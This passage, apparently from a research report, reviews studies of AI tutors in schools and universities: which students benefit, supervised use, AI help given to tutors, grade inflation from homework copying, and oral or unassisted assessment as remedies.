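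The Tennessee trial included only students who needed extra help, so it can't be used to compare them with high achievers. Within that group, Oreopoulos and Low found no clear differences by starting score, grade or background. In Maryland, the estimated loss was more than twice as large for students whose parents had not been to university as for other students. The overall loss is uncertain and the subgroup estimates are at least as uncertain, but the gap would be worrying if the loss were confirmed.

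Age also matters because most of these tutors depend on students asking for help. The youngest children hardly used their tutor and the Tennessee teenagers rarely asked theirs anything, while the Harvard students had to use theirs to complete the lesson. A design that worked with physics undergraduates may therefore not help a ten-year-old.

### Supervised use and AI for teachers

Supervision is the best-tested of the teaching practices, and the main evidence for it comes from Sierra Leone. The Tennessee sessions also had a teacher in the room, but an adult's presence there only got students to practise, not to talk to the tutor. In Sierra Leone, unlike in Tennessee, the teacher planned the lesson around the AI and discussed the results with the class.

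Another option is to give the AI only to the teacher, so that students can't copy from it. In a trial of Tutor CoPilot, which suggests replies to human tutors while they work, students whose tutors had the AI were four percentage points more likely to master a topic. Students of the least experienced tutors gained the most. According to Oreopoulos and colleagues, tutors with the AI asked more guiding questions and gave away fewer answers.

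### Unassisted and oral assessment

The case for unassisted assessment is strong if the aim is to find out what students know. Chirikov studied more than 500,000 grades at a Texas university in *Artificial Intelligence and Grade Inflation* (2026). The Decoder reports that in courses with a lot of writing and coding, the share of A grades rose by 13 percentage points after ChatGPT's release, mainly because of homework.

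*Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) shows how homework scores can mislead a teacher. In one course, 153 students were learning to write mathematical proofs, and about half, chosen at random, got earlier access to an AI helper. Their homework scores were 2.6 points higher than the other students', but their midterm scores, earned without AI, were 2.5 points lower. The true midterm difference could be anywhere from a 5.6-point loss to a 0.7-point gain, so the result does not establish harm, but the improvement in homework scores did not appear on the midterm.

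Exams without AI do much less to prevent over-reliance. The students in Turkey and in the Chinese county were all going to take such exams, and many still had a chatbot do their work. An exam shows the loss in learning only afterwards, when it may be too late to repair.

Changing what students earn marks for during the course may work better. *What's Old Is New* (2026) reports an experiment in a ten-week probability course in spring 2026. One group handed in homework for marks and was advised to avoid AI. The other also did the homework, but those marks came only from weekly small-group tutorials, so a copied solution earned nothing by itself. Both groups sat the same exams in class, and the tutorial students learned more.

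The tutorials changed both the teaching and the grading, so the experiment can't show how much either one mattered. Of these studies, it also comes closest to testing oral assessment. Asking a student why the second fraction in the marble problem is 4/9 would quickly expose a copied answer, and expecting that question might encourage the student to work it out. Oral assessment is a reasonable recommendation, but it is unknown whether an occasional oral exam would have the same effect as ten weeks of tutorials. Oral exams would also take far more of a teacher's time than marking a problem sheet.

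### Teaching students how AI fails

Students who don't expect AI to make mistakes rarely look for them, which is a reason to teach about those mistakes. However, general warnings have had mixed results, and a student who knows that chatbots invent facts still can't tell from that alone which sentence is false.

Training students to work with AI has somewhat better support, mainly from the study by Hong and others, in which students' critical thinking improved. In *Does AI Change How Students Learn?*, one economist taught two sections of a course in the same semester. The sections were identical except that students in one could use AI, were trained to use it, and had to disclose their use, while students in the other could not use it. The AI section did not earn better grades. With only one class in each group, differences between the two groups of students could have hidden a real effect.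 The AI section also received both the tool and the training, so the study can't separate their effects.

Practice at finding subject-matter errors is more promising, since the engineering students who knew to look for mistakes found just over half of them. A teacher could hand out ten chatbot solutions, say that three are wrong, and ask students to correct them. Students would have to do much of the mathematics themselves, so they would get some practice even if the exercise didn't reduce their trust in chatbots.
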